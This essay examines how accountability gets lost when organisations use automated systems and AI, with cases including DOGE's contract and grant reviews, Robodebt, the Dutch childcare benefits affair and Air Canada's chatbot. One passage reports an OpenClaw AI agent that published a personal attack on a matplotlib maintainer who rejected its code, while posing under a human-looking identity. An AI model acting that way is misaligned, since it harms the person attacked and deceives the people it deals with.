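An accountability sink leaves nobody to blame. In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different failure, in which people blame the wrong person. She called it a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. When an automated system fails, the human nearest to it absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company that made it. One of Elish's cases was Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot had disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, leaving the pilots in a confusing situation of a kind they had rarely practised. Much of the commentary afterwards was about pilot error.

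The gate attendant is in a sink because complaints stop with her, and she becomes a crumple zone if the airline disciplines her for upsetting a customer. A Working Library quotes Davies's principle that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it, which explains what is wrong with disciplining her. The principle is too strong as a description of politics, since ministers regularly answer for mistakes they could not have prevented. It works better as a warning about a caseworker whose name is on the letter but who has little power over what it says, because she has forty seconds to approve each of the program's recommendations.

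The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham focus more on the person who escapes accountability. They use the term "agency laundering" for cases where someone morally responsible for a result brings in a technology or process to help produce it, and lets this stop others from demanding an account. Using a scoring program isn't laundering by itself, but it becomes laundering if the head of the office calls the program neutral and scientific instead of explaining why she chose to rely on it. Unlike an accountability sink, which can develop unintentionally through years of sensible-looking policies, laundering is a wrong that a particular person or organisation commits. That makes it harder to prove, but it also gives people demanding an account someone to question.

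In *The New Yorker* in 2023, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang compared AI to management consultants such as McKinsey, whom bosses sometimes hire to recommend redundancies they already wanted. He argued that companies were already evading responsibility by saying they were only following an algorithm, although they had commissioned it themselves. In Chiang's comparison, the consultant makes an unpopular decision look like expertise, whereas an airline's seating policy only leaves the passenger with nobody to talk to. However, a committee can summon a consultant and ask who wanted the redundancies, which it cannot do with software.

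### Discretion that nobody admits to

Kevin Baker, in Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain* (2026), argues that bureaucracies have always relied heavily on judgement and have had to hide it. Rules never cover every case, so an organisation needs people to interpret them, notice exceptions and realise when a category no longer fits. But if it admits that results depend on these people, its procedures start to look like suggestions, and it loses the authority that comes from appearing to follow rules. Baker calls this conflict the "bureaucratic double bind". Staff therefore exercise judgement while pretending to follow the procedure.

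At the benefits office, for instance, an experienced caseworker might notice that the office has confused a father with a son of the same name in its files. She puts the case at the bottom of her pile until someone sorts it out. The manual doesn't tell her to do this, and her manager would rather not know. When the office buys software, the vendor programs what is in the manual, and anyone looking for savings either doesn't notice the caseworker's habit or sees it only as delay. "Encoded bureaucracy does not bend", Baker writes. "It shatters." The program stops the son's payments because of the father's income, as the written rules require.

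Bureaucracies can hide who made a decision without using a computer, as a story that 250bpm quotes from Davies's book shows. In April 1999, a KLM flight from Beijing brought 440 ground squirrels to Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport, on their way to a customer in Athens. They lacked the right import papers and nobody was able to send them back, so airport staff put all 440 into an industrial shredder, on the orders of the Dutch agriculture ministry. KLM's managers later said that the employees had acted "formally correctly" but had made an "assessment mistake". In other words, the airline had been relying on its employees to disobey the government if its instructions were horrible, and had probably never told them so.

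Baker's evidence is mostly military. He cites Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe's study of an American-led air operations centre during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where British officers ran some shifts. They worked more slowly than the Americans and reconsidered the risks before approving strikes. Fyfe recorded no friendly fire and no significant collateral damage on their shifts. Baker concludes that this kind of deliberation caught the mistakes, though later reformers measured it as delay. He applies the idea to the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

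The comparison between shifts only partly supports him. It covers one command centre in one war, and the British also had stricter rules of engagement, which may have saved as many lives as better judgement did. Hidden discretion can also harm people. A caseworker who quietly helps the families she likes can also delay the ones she doesn't, and a manager who would rather not know about the help won't hear about the delays.

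Baker has in mind software that applies fixed categories. A capable AI model in 2026 might well detect that a father and son share a name, and might flag the case without a rule for doing so. That would ease only one half of the double bind, because the office would again depend on judgement that is not in its manual. It would have to explain to a committee why it trusts the model, which may be harder than explaining why it trusts a caseworker with twenty years' experience.

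### Can there be no one to blame?

*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026), the most systematic attempt to list the ways AI escapes accountability, goes further than Davies or Baker. It objects that researchers usually treat failures of accountability, including Nissenbaum's four barriers, as obstacles to remove. It argues that some arrangements of people, software and institutions leave nobody who could answer for the outcome, however hard everyone tries, and calls this "constitutive AI unaccountability".

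They first searched a database for writing on AI or algorithms and unaccountability, which returned 472 results. After screening these and following up citations, they had 15 papers, which they read closely for conditions that prevent accountability. They then went back to 27 interviews with AI professionals that they had recorded for a wider project on AI accountability. Thirteen interviewees were technical specialists, seven were lawyers or legal scholars, and seven worked on the social side of AI. The resulting framework lists 20 conditions in nine categories, which fall into three groups.

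| Origin of the problem | Category | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Actor network dynamics | Responsibility spreads across teams, suppliers and customers |
| Structural | Sanction incapacity | The supposed culprit is software, which nobody can sue or imprison |
| Structural | Regulatory gap | The law is unclear, or developers have never heard of the relevant standards |
| Technological | Systemic ambiguity | Nobody can explain an output or trace it to its source |
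| Technological | Temporal rationalisation | The system works too fast to supervise, or changes until its documentation is out of date |
| Technological | Moral incapacity | The software cannot understand blame or learn from punishment |
| Normative | Accountability displacement | People pass the blame to users, to suppliers or to the AI |
| Normative | Ideological rationalisation | People describe AI as inevitable or impossible to govern |
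| Normative | Economic-driven prioritisation | Firms put speed and profit before answering for results |

Ideological rationalisation is the category closest to the argument about AI's future. Its only condition, which Nguyen and colleagues call "discursive insulation", closely resembles the consent claim. A committee that thinks nobody can control AI stops expecting the head of the benefits office to have controlled it. People can describe other things as uncontrollable too. Davies told Salon that the bond market is "a fantastic accountability sink", because politicians can present their own choices as its inevitable consequences.

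The mechanism is plausible, but the study has little direct evidence of it. The 15 academic papers in the study contained 27 passages about discursive insulation, while the 27 interviews contained four. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people who work with AI either fail to recognise such talk or take it for granted. Another possible explanation is that academics overestimate how much it matters. The passage counts don't show how often people use the excuse or how often it works. The study also found eight links between its categories that were each supported by at least three passages, but none involved ideological rationalisation.

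Nguyen and colleagues then turned each condition into a question and applied the questions to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that carries out long tasks with little supervision. An OpenClaw agent had submitted code to matplotlib, a popular software library. When a maintainer rejected it, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent had a human-looking identity on several websites, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw supported the agent.

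The study detected 17 of its 20 conditions in this case. The score is less striking than it seems, because several of the questions would get the same answer for any AI system now in use, such as whether the system is a legal person, whether it resembles a natural person and whether it can understand or learn from consequences. Discursive insulation was one of the three conditions it did not detect.

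Nguyen and colleagues use "however hard everyone tries" to mean that no effort will succeed while the arrangement stays as it is. They accept that a government could change the arrangement, for instance by making humans liable regardless of fault. Software's inability to feel remorse is an obstacle only to holding the software itself accountable. In the OpenClaw case, a person had set up the agent and left it running, and the immediate problem was that nobody knew who that person was.

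### Files, appeals and logs

Weber also lists features of bureaucracy that make officials easier to hold to account, although people who compare AI to bureaucracy usually have its vices in mind. Offices keep written files, so a court can see who signed what. Each office has defined powers, so others can establish whose job something was even after that person has left. People can also appeal a decision to a higher office through a regulated process, which the passenger at the gate could not do. Even the worst bureaucracies produce evidence. Robin (2015), in *The Epic Bureaucrat*, recalls that the Nazis were so fond of red tape that they left typewritten records of their crimes "in at least ten copies".

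Arendt thought that courts could still hold individuals responsible under rule by Nobody. Her 1960s lecture *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* discusses the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps and whose defence was partly that he had been a small cog in a machine. The judges rejected this argument. Arendt explains that a court tries a person, and if he blames the system, the court asks, "And why, if you please, did you become a cog". To shift the responsibility, he has to name other people, who may then become defendants.

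On this account, "rule by Nobody" describes how a bureaucracy seems to the citizens who deal with it, even though people inside it make the decisions. One of 250bpm's own examples supports this. A credit company's cards had room for only 24 characters, so it rejected every applicant with a longer name, without telling them why. Employees had pointed out the problem, and a business team had decided that redesigning the card was not worth the trouble. The essay says that nobody was accountable, but a court could have quickly identified that team if anyone had brought a case.

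"The AI did it" should be no better an excuse than "the system did it", because someone chose the AI and kept using it. But human staff, unlike software, can be witnesses. Eichmann could name others who were involved, and clerks remember who told them to hurry and sometimes tell a journalist. When an office replaces forty caseworkers with a program, it removes forty people who could have been scapegoats or witnesses.

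Automation may give an office much better records. A clerk's file shows what she decided and perhaps a sentence about why, but nobody can rerun her decision to see whether she would have treated a different family the same way. A program can log every input, the version of the rules it applied and the time to the second. If the rules are fixed, an auditor can change one fact about a household, run the case again and see whether the answer changes. One engineer told Nguyen and colleagues that with traditional software it is clear when "line 300 in a specific file caused the problem". Automation with fixed rules makes a decision easier to trace than it was on paper, provided that somebody keeps the logs and somebody outside the office can see them.

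The same engineer said that AI models are different because they are probabilistic and no single line of code is at fault. An auditor can still test a model by changing the inputs, but the test shows only how the model behaves, not which human choice caused it. Tracing is even harder if the model keeps learning after release and nobody has kept the old versions, if the vendor treats the model's workings as a trade secret, or if one AI agent hands work to others faster than anyone can follow. The office could avoid much of this by requiring the vendor, in its contract, to keep old versions and let auditors in. Nguyen and colleagues cite the computer scientist Joshua Kroll, who argued in 2018 that algorithms stay inscrutable because of who holds power, not because of any inherent limit of computation.

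Good records can also mislead. Artificial Bureaucracy recounts how, during the Kosovo war in 1999, American intelligence analysts had a street address for a Yugoslav procurement agency but no coordinates. They worked out a location from outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy, 440 metres away, for the agency. Several reviews missed the error because each relied on the one before, and the growing file made a single error look like repeated confirmation. The bombs killed three Chinese journalists. The State Department had known that the embassy had moved, but the military's database still had the old information. An automated log could reproduce the same failure even if it recorded the time of every step.

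People sometimes supply information that the records lack. On 1 February 1991, an airliner landed on top of a small commuter plane at Los Angeles International Airport, and 35 people died. The controller, Robin Lee Wascher, had gone off duty when she realised what must have happened. According to 250bpm, she went back to the tower, pointed to the commuter flight and told her supervisor that this was the plane the airliner had hit. Nobody punished her, which made it easier for her to testify in full later. The investigators found broken radar, poor visibility and too many distracting duties.

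A log at the benefits office could record that the program gave one household a score of 0.82 and stopped its payments at 3:14 a.m., but not why the office had set the threshold at 0.8 instead of 0.9, which would have let most of the affected families keep their payments. To find out, the committee would need the minutes of the meeting where the threshold was chosen, or someone who attended it.

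## What happens when AI is presented as a way to govern?

Meeting minutes are useful only if somebody still wants to know why an office made its choices, and according to the consent claim, talk about AI can stop people from asking. The American writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio made the strongest version of this argument in February 2025, when staff of the new Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) were moving into US federal agencies to cut spending. Despite its name, DOGE was a small part of the president's executive office. The businessman Elon Musk led it unofficially until the end of May.

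### From whether to how

*Anatomy of an AI Coup* (Salvaggio, 2025) calls AI "a technology for manufacturing excuses". A government that wants to abolish an office would normally have to explain why, and the office's defenders would reply. If the government says "AI can do it" instead, people discuss how the AI would work and whether it would be accurate, rather than whether the office should go. The government then gets its way without having argued for abolishing the office.

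Salvaggio thinks the AI only has to look like a plausible replacement for government staff for long enough to get them out, even if it can't do the job well. Their knowledge leaves with them, and whoever writes the chatbot's standing instructions can then change what the office does. If the system breaks down, the government needs the people who built it to repair it. DOGE had to act quickly, before opposition formed, because it could not have persuaded the public.

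Consent in this sense is much weaker than approval. It only requires that people argue about something else until it is too late to refuse. That makes the claim more believable but also harder to test, because a distracted public looks a lot like an indifferent one.

Salvaggio also argues that Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and others have warned of an AI catastrophe for so long that many legislators see AI as a threat only Silicon Valley can control. A crisis caused by badly automated government would therefore give Silicon Valley more power. He doesn't name a legislator who sees AI this way.

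He also calls it a delusion that language models can make meaningful inferences about the world. That judgment looks wrong now, but he advises opponents not to dwell on technical limits, because companies keep promising to overcome them. Even a much better program could not establish whether Congress wanted the office abolished.

A supporter of DOGE could reply that voters elect presidents to change what offices do. Asking how a machine would do an office's work may also bring people back to the question of whether the office should exist. Anyone planning a replacement in detail has to list what the staff do, and may find more of it worth keeping than expected.

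### Promises and tools

DOGE and its allies promised that AI would replace officials. Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla engineer who ran a technology service at the General Services Administration, told his staff that the programs left after the cuts would be a "huge opportunity for technology and automation". An official who was following DOGE told The Washington Post that it ultimately aimed to replace "the human workforce with machines" (Schneier and Sanders, 2025, *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*).

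DOGE used a Meta model to sort emails in which federal employees listed five things they had accomplished that week, according to WIRED reporting recounted in *Musk, AI, and the Weaponization of 'Administrative Error'* (Salvaggio, 2025). DOGE also introduced an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" intended to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals and pays disability benefits, came closest to saying "AI can do it". It planned to cut around 80,000 of its nearly 500,000 staff. In March 2025 one of its senior officials told DOGE that AI and other changes could greatly speed up disability claims, which took 130 days on average. A pilot project was deciding 3 per cent of recent claims in under 30 days, and he wanted to reach 30 per cent and then go higher. Unlike most promises about AI, this target is one that anybody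 can check later.

Salvaggio's argument is mainly about AI as a replacement for people, but DOGE used its best-documented tools to choose what to cut. ChatGPT, for example, helped to cancel funding for history books, and nobody suggested that it would write them instead. These tools therefore test Salvaggio's argument only indirectly.

### The "munchable" contracts

On 26 February 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to review their contracts and grants within 30 days. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in government or health care, started work for DOGE at the VA on 17 March. The next day, he wrote a program to review the VA's contracts, using AI to help with the code. ProPublica (2025) obtained the program and the list of contracts it had flagged, and interviewed Lavingia.

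The program made two passes. In the first, it sent an OpenAI model the opening 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words, to extract details such as the contract's total value. In the second, it used the model to judge from the same text whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the VA could cancel it. Lavingia instructed the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and to flag work that VA staff could easily do themselves, but did not explain how the VA operates or which contracts the law requires.

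The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000 and the correct figures were in public databases. It flagged internet service for VA offices as too remote from patient care. For another contract, it marked every detail "not found" but still flagged it. ProPublica found that this contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that hospital staff use to move patients. The model flagged more than 500 contracts on the grounds that VA staff could take over the work, although the VA had a hiring freeze.

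How Lavingia revised his instructions may matter more than these mistakes. ProPublica found that whenever he clarified them to correct a past error, the model had flagged too few contracts. His changes moved the instructions towards a result somebody had in mind. He thought a DOGE colleague had probably told him that an earlier version wasn't "aggressive enough".

The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica confirmed that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene sequencer used in developing cancer treatments. The VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts in all, and Democrats on the Senate committee that oversees it later counted 655. The overlap doesn't prove that the program caused any of the cancellations, because VA staff might have picked the same contracts without it. The VA said its employees reviewed each decision several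 times. Lavingia said he would "never recommend someone run my code and do what it says". He also said that people reviewed every contract before it ended, and that VA staff had corrected the wrong values.

The cuts had started before Lavingia arrived. Earlier in the year DOGE had sent VA staff its own choices of contracts to cancel, sometimes giving them only hours to object, and one email limited each defence of a contract to 255 characters. A letter from the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs quotes a press release of 3 March, two weeks before his first day, in which the VA was already assuring the public that career staff could stop a cancellation. Lavingia told ProPublica that reviewing 90,000 contracts in 30 days was impossible "unless you write some code", then added that even with code it wasn't really possible. AI therefore did not start the cuts, but it may have helped keep the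 deadline in place, because a program that seemed to meet it gave officials one less reason to ask for more time. If so, this was a small-scale example of Salvaggio's mechanism affecting people inside the government.

Nobody has fully answered for the errors. VA employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions, as happens in an accountability sink. The VA's press secretary praised the review as a "commonsense precedent". Government Executive (2025) reported that in June two senators asked the department's inspector general to investigate the cancellations and AI's role in them. Lawmakers also complained that the VA had given them incomplete and inaccurate lists of cancelled contracts, according to ProPublica. Lavingia gave the fullest explanation, but he said he did not decide which contracts to cancel. DOGE had already dismissed him after he gave a magazine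 an interview about his work.

### Reasons of under 120 characters

A lawsuit produced much better evidence about a second tool. In April 2025, DOGE cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that supports scholars, museums and archives. Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled in May 2026 that the cancellations were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. Her opinion in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026) reconstructs what happened from emails, spreadsheets and testimony.

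Two DOGE employees in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, ran the review. Before their first meeting with the endowment, Fox had searched its grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot" and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". The endowment's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, testified that the aim was to start again with "a clean slate".

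Fox then turned to grants that the endowment's own staff had judged unrelated to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the president had ordered agencies to stop funding. He gave ChatGPT a short description of each grant and asked whether it related "at all to DEI", without defining DEI. The answer had to begin with yes or no and give a reason, all in under 120 characters. ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and for a whaling museum that wanted its new exhibition to be "inclusive".

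Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written these reasons. He still objected to some of them in an email, though he conceded, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice and sent the notices under his name.

Here AI mostly supplied reasons for a decision people had already more or less made. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years. By McMahon's count, DOGE cancelled 1,057 grants as related to DEI, so around 400 others were cancelled without that label. The following month the president proposed abolishing the whole endowment, UPI reported. Still, ChatGPT may have determined whether particular grants were cancelled, because Cavanaugh testified that nothing related to DEI could be on the list to keep.

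The government's lawyers suggested that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any discrimination. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument" and noted that nobody had produced an example of Fox disagreeing with ChatGPT's answer and keeping a grant. The government eventually had to explain itself. It first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI, and handed over about 3,700 more after McMahon ordered it to complete the record.

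People also chose which grants to cancel at the National Science Foundation. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) reports that DOGE initiated cancellations there and the White House flagged grants to cut.

### Bureaucracy as a chain of command

Some people who wanted to replace officials with AI probably believed it would work. To explain why, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argue that people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches humans in every area, tend to imagine bureaucracy as a chain of command. The leader gives an order, and each rank loses or distorts some of it as it passes down. On this view, officials are mainly a source of error, and a machine that did exactly as it was told would be an improvement.

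In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) quote Dean Ball, who later became the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Ball predicted that a manager would be able to say "jump" and up to millions of AI agents would ask "how high?"

Their alternative begins with Herbert Simon, who studied public administration and pioneered AI. Simon held that people can't process enough information to find the best solution to most problems, so they "satisfice", or settle for one that is good enough. Organisations help by dividing up what each person has to pay attention to. But an organisation's goals often conflict and can't be measured in a common unit. In the 1930s, the Work Projects Administration was supposed both to revive the American economy and to give the unemployed immediate help, and the project that hired the most people right away was not necessarily the one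 that did the most for the economy. Leaders seldom resolve such conflicts completely, so officials at every level have to, and they revise the goals as they go. An AI model can propose a balance between the goals, but there is no correct answer to check it against.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom added that orders from the top may account for only a small part of coordination. Much of the rest comes from officials adjusting to one another. For example, a caseworker at the benefits office might, without any order from a minister, call the city's housing department and ask it to delay an eviction while she checks a file.

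The argument from Simon holds however capable AI becomes, because somebody still has to decide whose loss matters more, and in a democracy people expect to know who decided. Farrell and Shalizi are less convincing when they suggest that AI will handle unusual cases badly. They reason that statistical models become more accurate on common cases by becoming less accurate on rare ones, often without warning. But tired officials miss rare cases too, and only a comparison on real files could show who misses more. AI agents may also be able to adjust to one another as officials do. Farrell and Shalizi expect language models to be very good at some work of this kind, such as translating between the jargons of the American armed services.

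The most direct evidence on whether the chain-of-command picture influenced DOGE is a conversation from shortly after the 2024 election. One of the two asked somebody close to DOGE whether firing large numbers of experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it wouldn't matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of those jobs anyway. Even if that forecast had been right, an agency that lost its experts in early 2025 would have had no AGI to replace them until 2026. *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* (Farrell, 2026) describes speculation about AI as only one justification for the cuts. Farrell thinks it very unlikely that Russell Vought, the president's budget director, had been reading manifestos about machine government.

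### The same tools in other hands

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders criticized DOGE early, but they did not want its opponents to give up on AI. Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *DOGE's Flops Shouldn't Spell Doom for AI in Government* that the problem was the aims of the people in charge. Under President Biden, agencies had disclosed more than 2,000 uses of AI in development, including one to assess damage after disasters. AI could also do a first review of the documents in applications for disability benefits, where by their figures 30,000 Americans a year die waiting. Schneier and Sanders want agencies to disclose each use in detail, as Canada does, and want independent inspectors to enforce the rules.

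The VA's program partly supports them. A list of possibly wasteful contracts would have been an ordinary management tool if the prices had been right and knowledgeable staff had been given several months to check it.

Yet Schneier and Sanders's own earlier warning was partly about the technology. They had described the civil service as ballast because a new president's orders have little effect until many people change what they do, and those people can stall. If AI did the work, a president could turn a welfare programme against a disfavoured group by changing one prompt. Schneier and Sanders accept that the same speed could serve voters who had chosen a new direction. Good intentions are therefore not enough, and the inspectors need to be in place before AI replaces civil servants. In 2025 the administration fired inspectors general while DOGE was expanding its use of AI, and for months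 it was unclear who was accountable for DOGE.

### Who was persuaded?

Showing that the promise of AI won consent would require evidence that people dropped an objection because of it. Such evidence could be an email in which a member of Congress wrote that she opposed closing an office until she heard that software would take over its work. An experiment could test whether a promise of AI makes voters more willing to accept the same closure. Researchers could also compare agencies to see whether cuts met less resistance where officials had promised automation.

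Neither Salvaggio nor Farrell and Shalizi offer evidence of this kind. The remark about 2026 is the nearest thing to it, but it came from someone already close to DOGE, and a belief that reassures such a supporter may not persuade opponents.

Secrecy about the use of AI counts against the claim in both documented cases. The letters that cancelled the humanities grants cited the president's agenda and did not mention AI, so AI cannot have helped the recipients accept their loss. McDonald also gave in without knowing that AI was involved. Fox had told him that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top", which Cavanaugh later admitted was a tactic to hurry him. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, points out that the VA did not disclose how much AI had helped to choose contracts. Lavingia had, however, put a version of his code online in March with Musk's permission.

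Many people did object. Scholars sued, senators demanded an investigation, and Salvaggio credits Musk's public performance with provoking the first successful protest movement of Trump's second term. Salvaggio could answer that his theory only requires the objections to come too late. Cavanaugh testified that DOGE moved quickly so that government employees could not delay cancellations, which supports Salvaggio's point about speed. But Fox's keyword searches were also quick, and they didn't need AI.

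By June 2025, Salvaggio was calling language models "pretext generators" and arguing that the administration blamed its tools for results it wanted. This argument fits the humanities grants better than his February essay does. But it is mainly about shifting blame, and one of his examples is the deportation of Kilmar Abrego Garcia, which the administration called an "administrative error" without mentioning AI.

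## Who has answered for harm when organisations deployed automated systems?

The scholars who sued over the humanities grants waited about a year for a ruling. People harmed by other automated systems have usually waited longer, and some are still waiting. To compare their cases, we can ask who chose to deploy each system, what it did, what the organisation said when people challenged it, and who finally answered for the harm.

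### Dividing by 26

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government sent debt notices to people it accused of claiming too much in benefits, under a scheme known as Robodebt. The Department of Human Services developed the proposal and the Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure, according to the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. It collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, The New Daily (2023) reports.

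The tax office knew what a person had earned in a year, but benefits depended on what she had earned each fortnight. The department's central step was to divide the annual figure by 26 and treat the result as her income in every fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the other half. Her annual income of A$26,000 averaged A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden A$1,000 of earnings in each fortnight she was on benefits, when she had earned nothing. She then had to find old payslips to prove that she owed nothing. Computers let the department make this mistake on a large scale, but it involved only simple division, so nobody needed machine learning to make it or expertise in AI to detect it.

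Officials had many chances to stop the scheme. Witnesses told the royal commission that some officials ignored serious questions and advice about whether it was legal. Some people won appeals at a tribunal, but the department did not take those losses to a higher court, where a ruling might have bound it in every other case. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in 2019. The government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020 and to pay victims a further A$475 million in 2025.

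A new government set up the Robodebt Royal Commission in August 2022 to investigate what its predecessors had done. Catherine Holmes, a former judge, led the commission, which heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents. In her report, she made 57 recommendations and called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In a sealed chapter, she recommended referring individuals for civil and criminal prosecution. She also criticised the offices of the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner, which should have questioned the scheme throughout, in what barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) calls "damning comments".

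Australia's anti-corruption watchdog later found that a deputy secretary had acted corruptly by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. Canberra Daily reports that the watchdog did not refer her or a second official to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence, and the key admissions made to its investigators could not be used in a criminal trial. Officials may have to answer an inquiry's questions, but prosecutors may then be unable to use the answers, which makes it hard to get both an explanation and a punishment. The watchdog found that Scott Morrison, the minister in 2015 and later prime minister, was not corrupt, and blamed departments for his failure to realise that their advice was misleading.

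Warnings of AI catastrophe had no obvious connection to Robodebt, which ended more than three years before the pause letter. Holmes wrote that the evidence showed welfare fraud was minuscule, but that ministers had for years given the opposite impression because anti-welfare rhetoric is "easy populism" (Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the passage). Politicians may well have won acceptance for Robodebt by exaggerating how much people on benefits cheated.

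### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, used a more advanced system, a model that learned from past cases and scored applications for the risk of error. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how a foreign nationality could raise an applicant's score, and how the official who opened the file was not told why the score was high. This is closely similar to the imaginary benefits office with its threshold of 0.8.

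But the penalty came from the tax authority's reading of the law, not from the model. The authority read the law as all-or-nothing, so if a parent had left out a signature or underpaid her own small share of the costs, she had to repay the whole year's benefit. That could be tens of thousands of euros, and some families lost their homes. Officials also decided, without an algorithm, to treat whole groups of parents as suspects because those parents had used the same childminding agency.

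When parents asked for their files, officials gave some of them pages with nearly every line blacked out. Going to court didn't help much either, because the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the repayment rule until October 2019. In *Unprecedented Injustice*, published in December 2020, a parliamentary committee blamed the tax authority, ministers, the judges and parliament itself, which had passed the law. The affair counts against the view that harm goes unanswered mainly because nobody can understand the software, since the judges understood the repayment rule and upheld it.

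The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021, though the same prime minister led the next one. The government first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected and has since recognised more than 40,000 as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000. The data protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for how it used people's nationality. No official went to prison. As in Australia, the institution was held to account much more fully than any individual. The worst of the harm happened before most politicians had heard of superintelligence.

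### An airline disowns its chatbot

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot answered that customers could travel first and apply for the discount within 90 days, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights, applied within a week and spent months exchanging emails with the airline. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem, but the airline still refused the refund.

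Moffatt took Air Canada to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) rejected the airline's defence, which he said suggested "in effect" that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this a "remarkable submission". He reasoned that a chatbot is just part of a website and that the airline is responsible for everything on its website. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

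Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from any of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and gave no reason. The same argument would apparently have applied to a human at the call centre. Rivers suggested the theory of a separate legal entity while trying to make sense of the argument, though people often retell the case as if Air Canada itself had claimed that its chatbot was a person.

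Still, this is the clearest failure to shift blame among these cases, and it suggests that a forum may need to know little about how a system works to hold its deployer responsible. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. Rivers did not need to know, because he only had to decide whether the airline had taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot's answers were accurate. The airline could not explain why customers should trust one page of its site more than another, and Rivers ruled against it.

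The facts were simple and Moffatt had kept a screenshot, but most people would not spend fifteen months pursuing C$650. The tribunal's rulings also do not bind other courts. The conversation took place nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so fear of advanced AI can't explain the airline's excuse or the wait.

### The insurer that says its tool decided nothing

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, sells Medicare Advantage plans, private versions of the public insurance for older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need care after leaving hospital. In November 2023, patients and the families of patients who had died sued in Minnesota. They allege that UnitedHealth stopped paying for nursing homes and rehabilitation when the predicted period ended, although doctors thought the patients needed longer.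 They also allege that patients who appealed won more than nine times in ten, but only about one in 500 appealed. If so, appeals usually helped the patients who made them but were too rare to matter much to the company. The high success rate doesn't prove that the other refusals were wrong, because the people who appeal may have the strongest cases.

UnitedHealth's defence is nearly the opposite of what the theory of blame-shifting predicts, which is that the insurer would blame the algorithm. A company spokesperson quoted in the Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* described the tool as a guide that helps staff to inform families about the care a patient may need, and said that coverage decisions follow the government's criteria and the terms of the plan. If that is true, people at UnitedHealth made every refusal, and the company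 cannot blame the tool. But the defence may help the company in another way, because the company is asking the court to see thousands of separate medical judgements where the plaintiffs see one policy.

The plaintiffs have turned the case into something close to an ordinary complaint about a broken contract. They argue in *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that they paid premiums for someone to review their insurance claims, and would not have paid as much had they known that the company would substitute nH Predict. A judge can rule on this argument without deciding whether software can practise medicine. In February 2025 the judge let some of the legal claims go ahead, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*.

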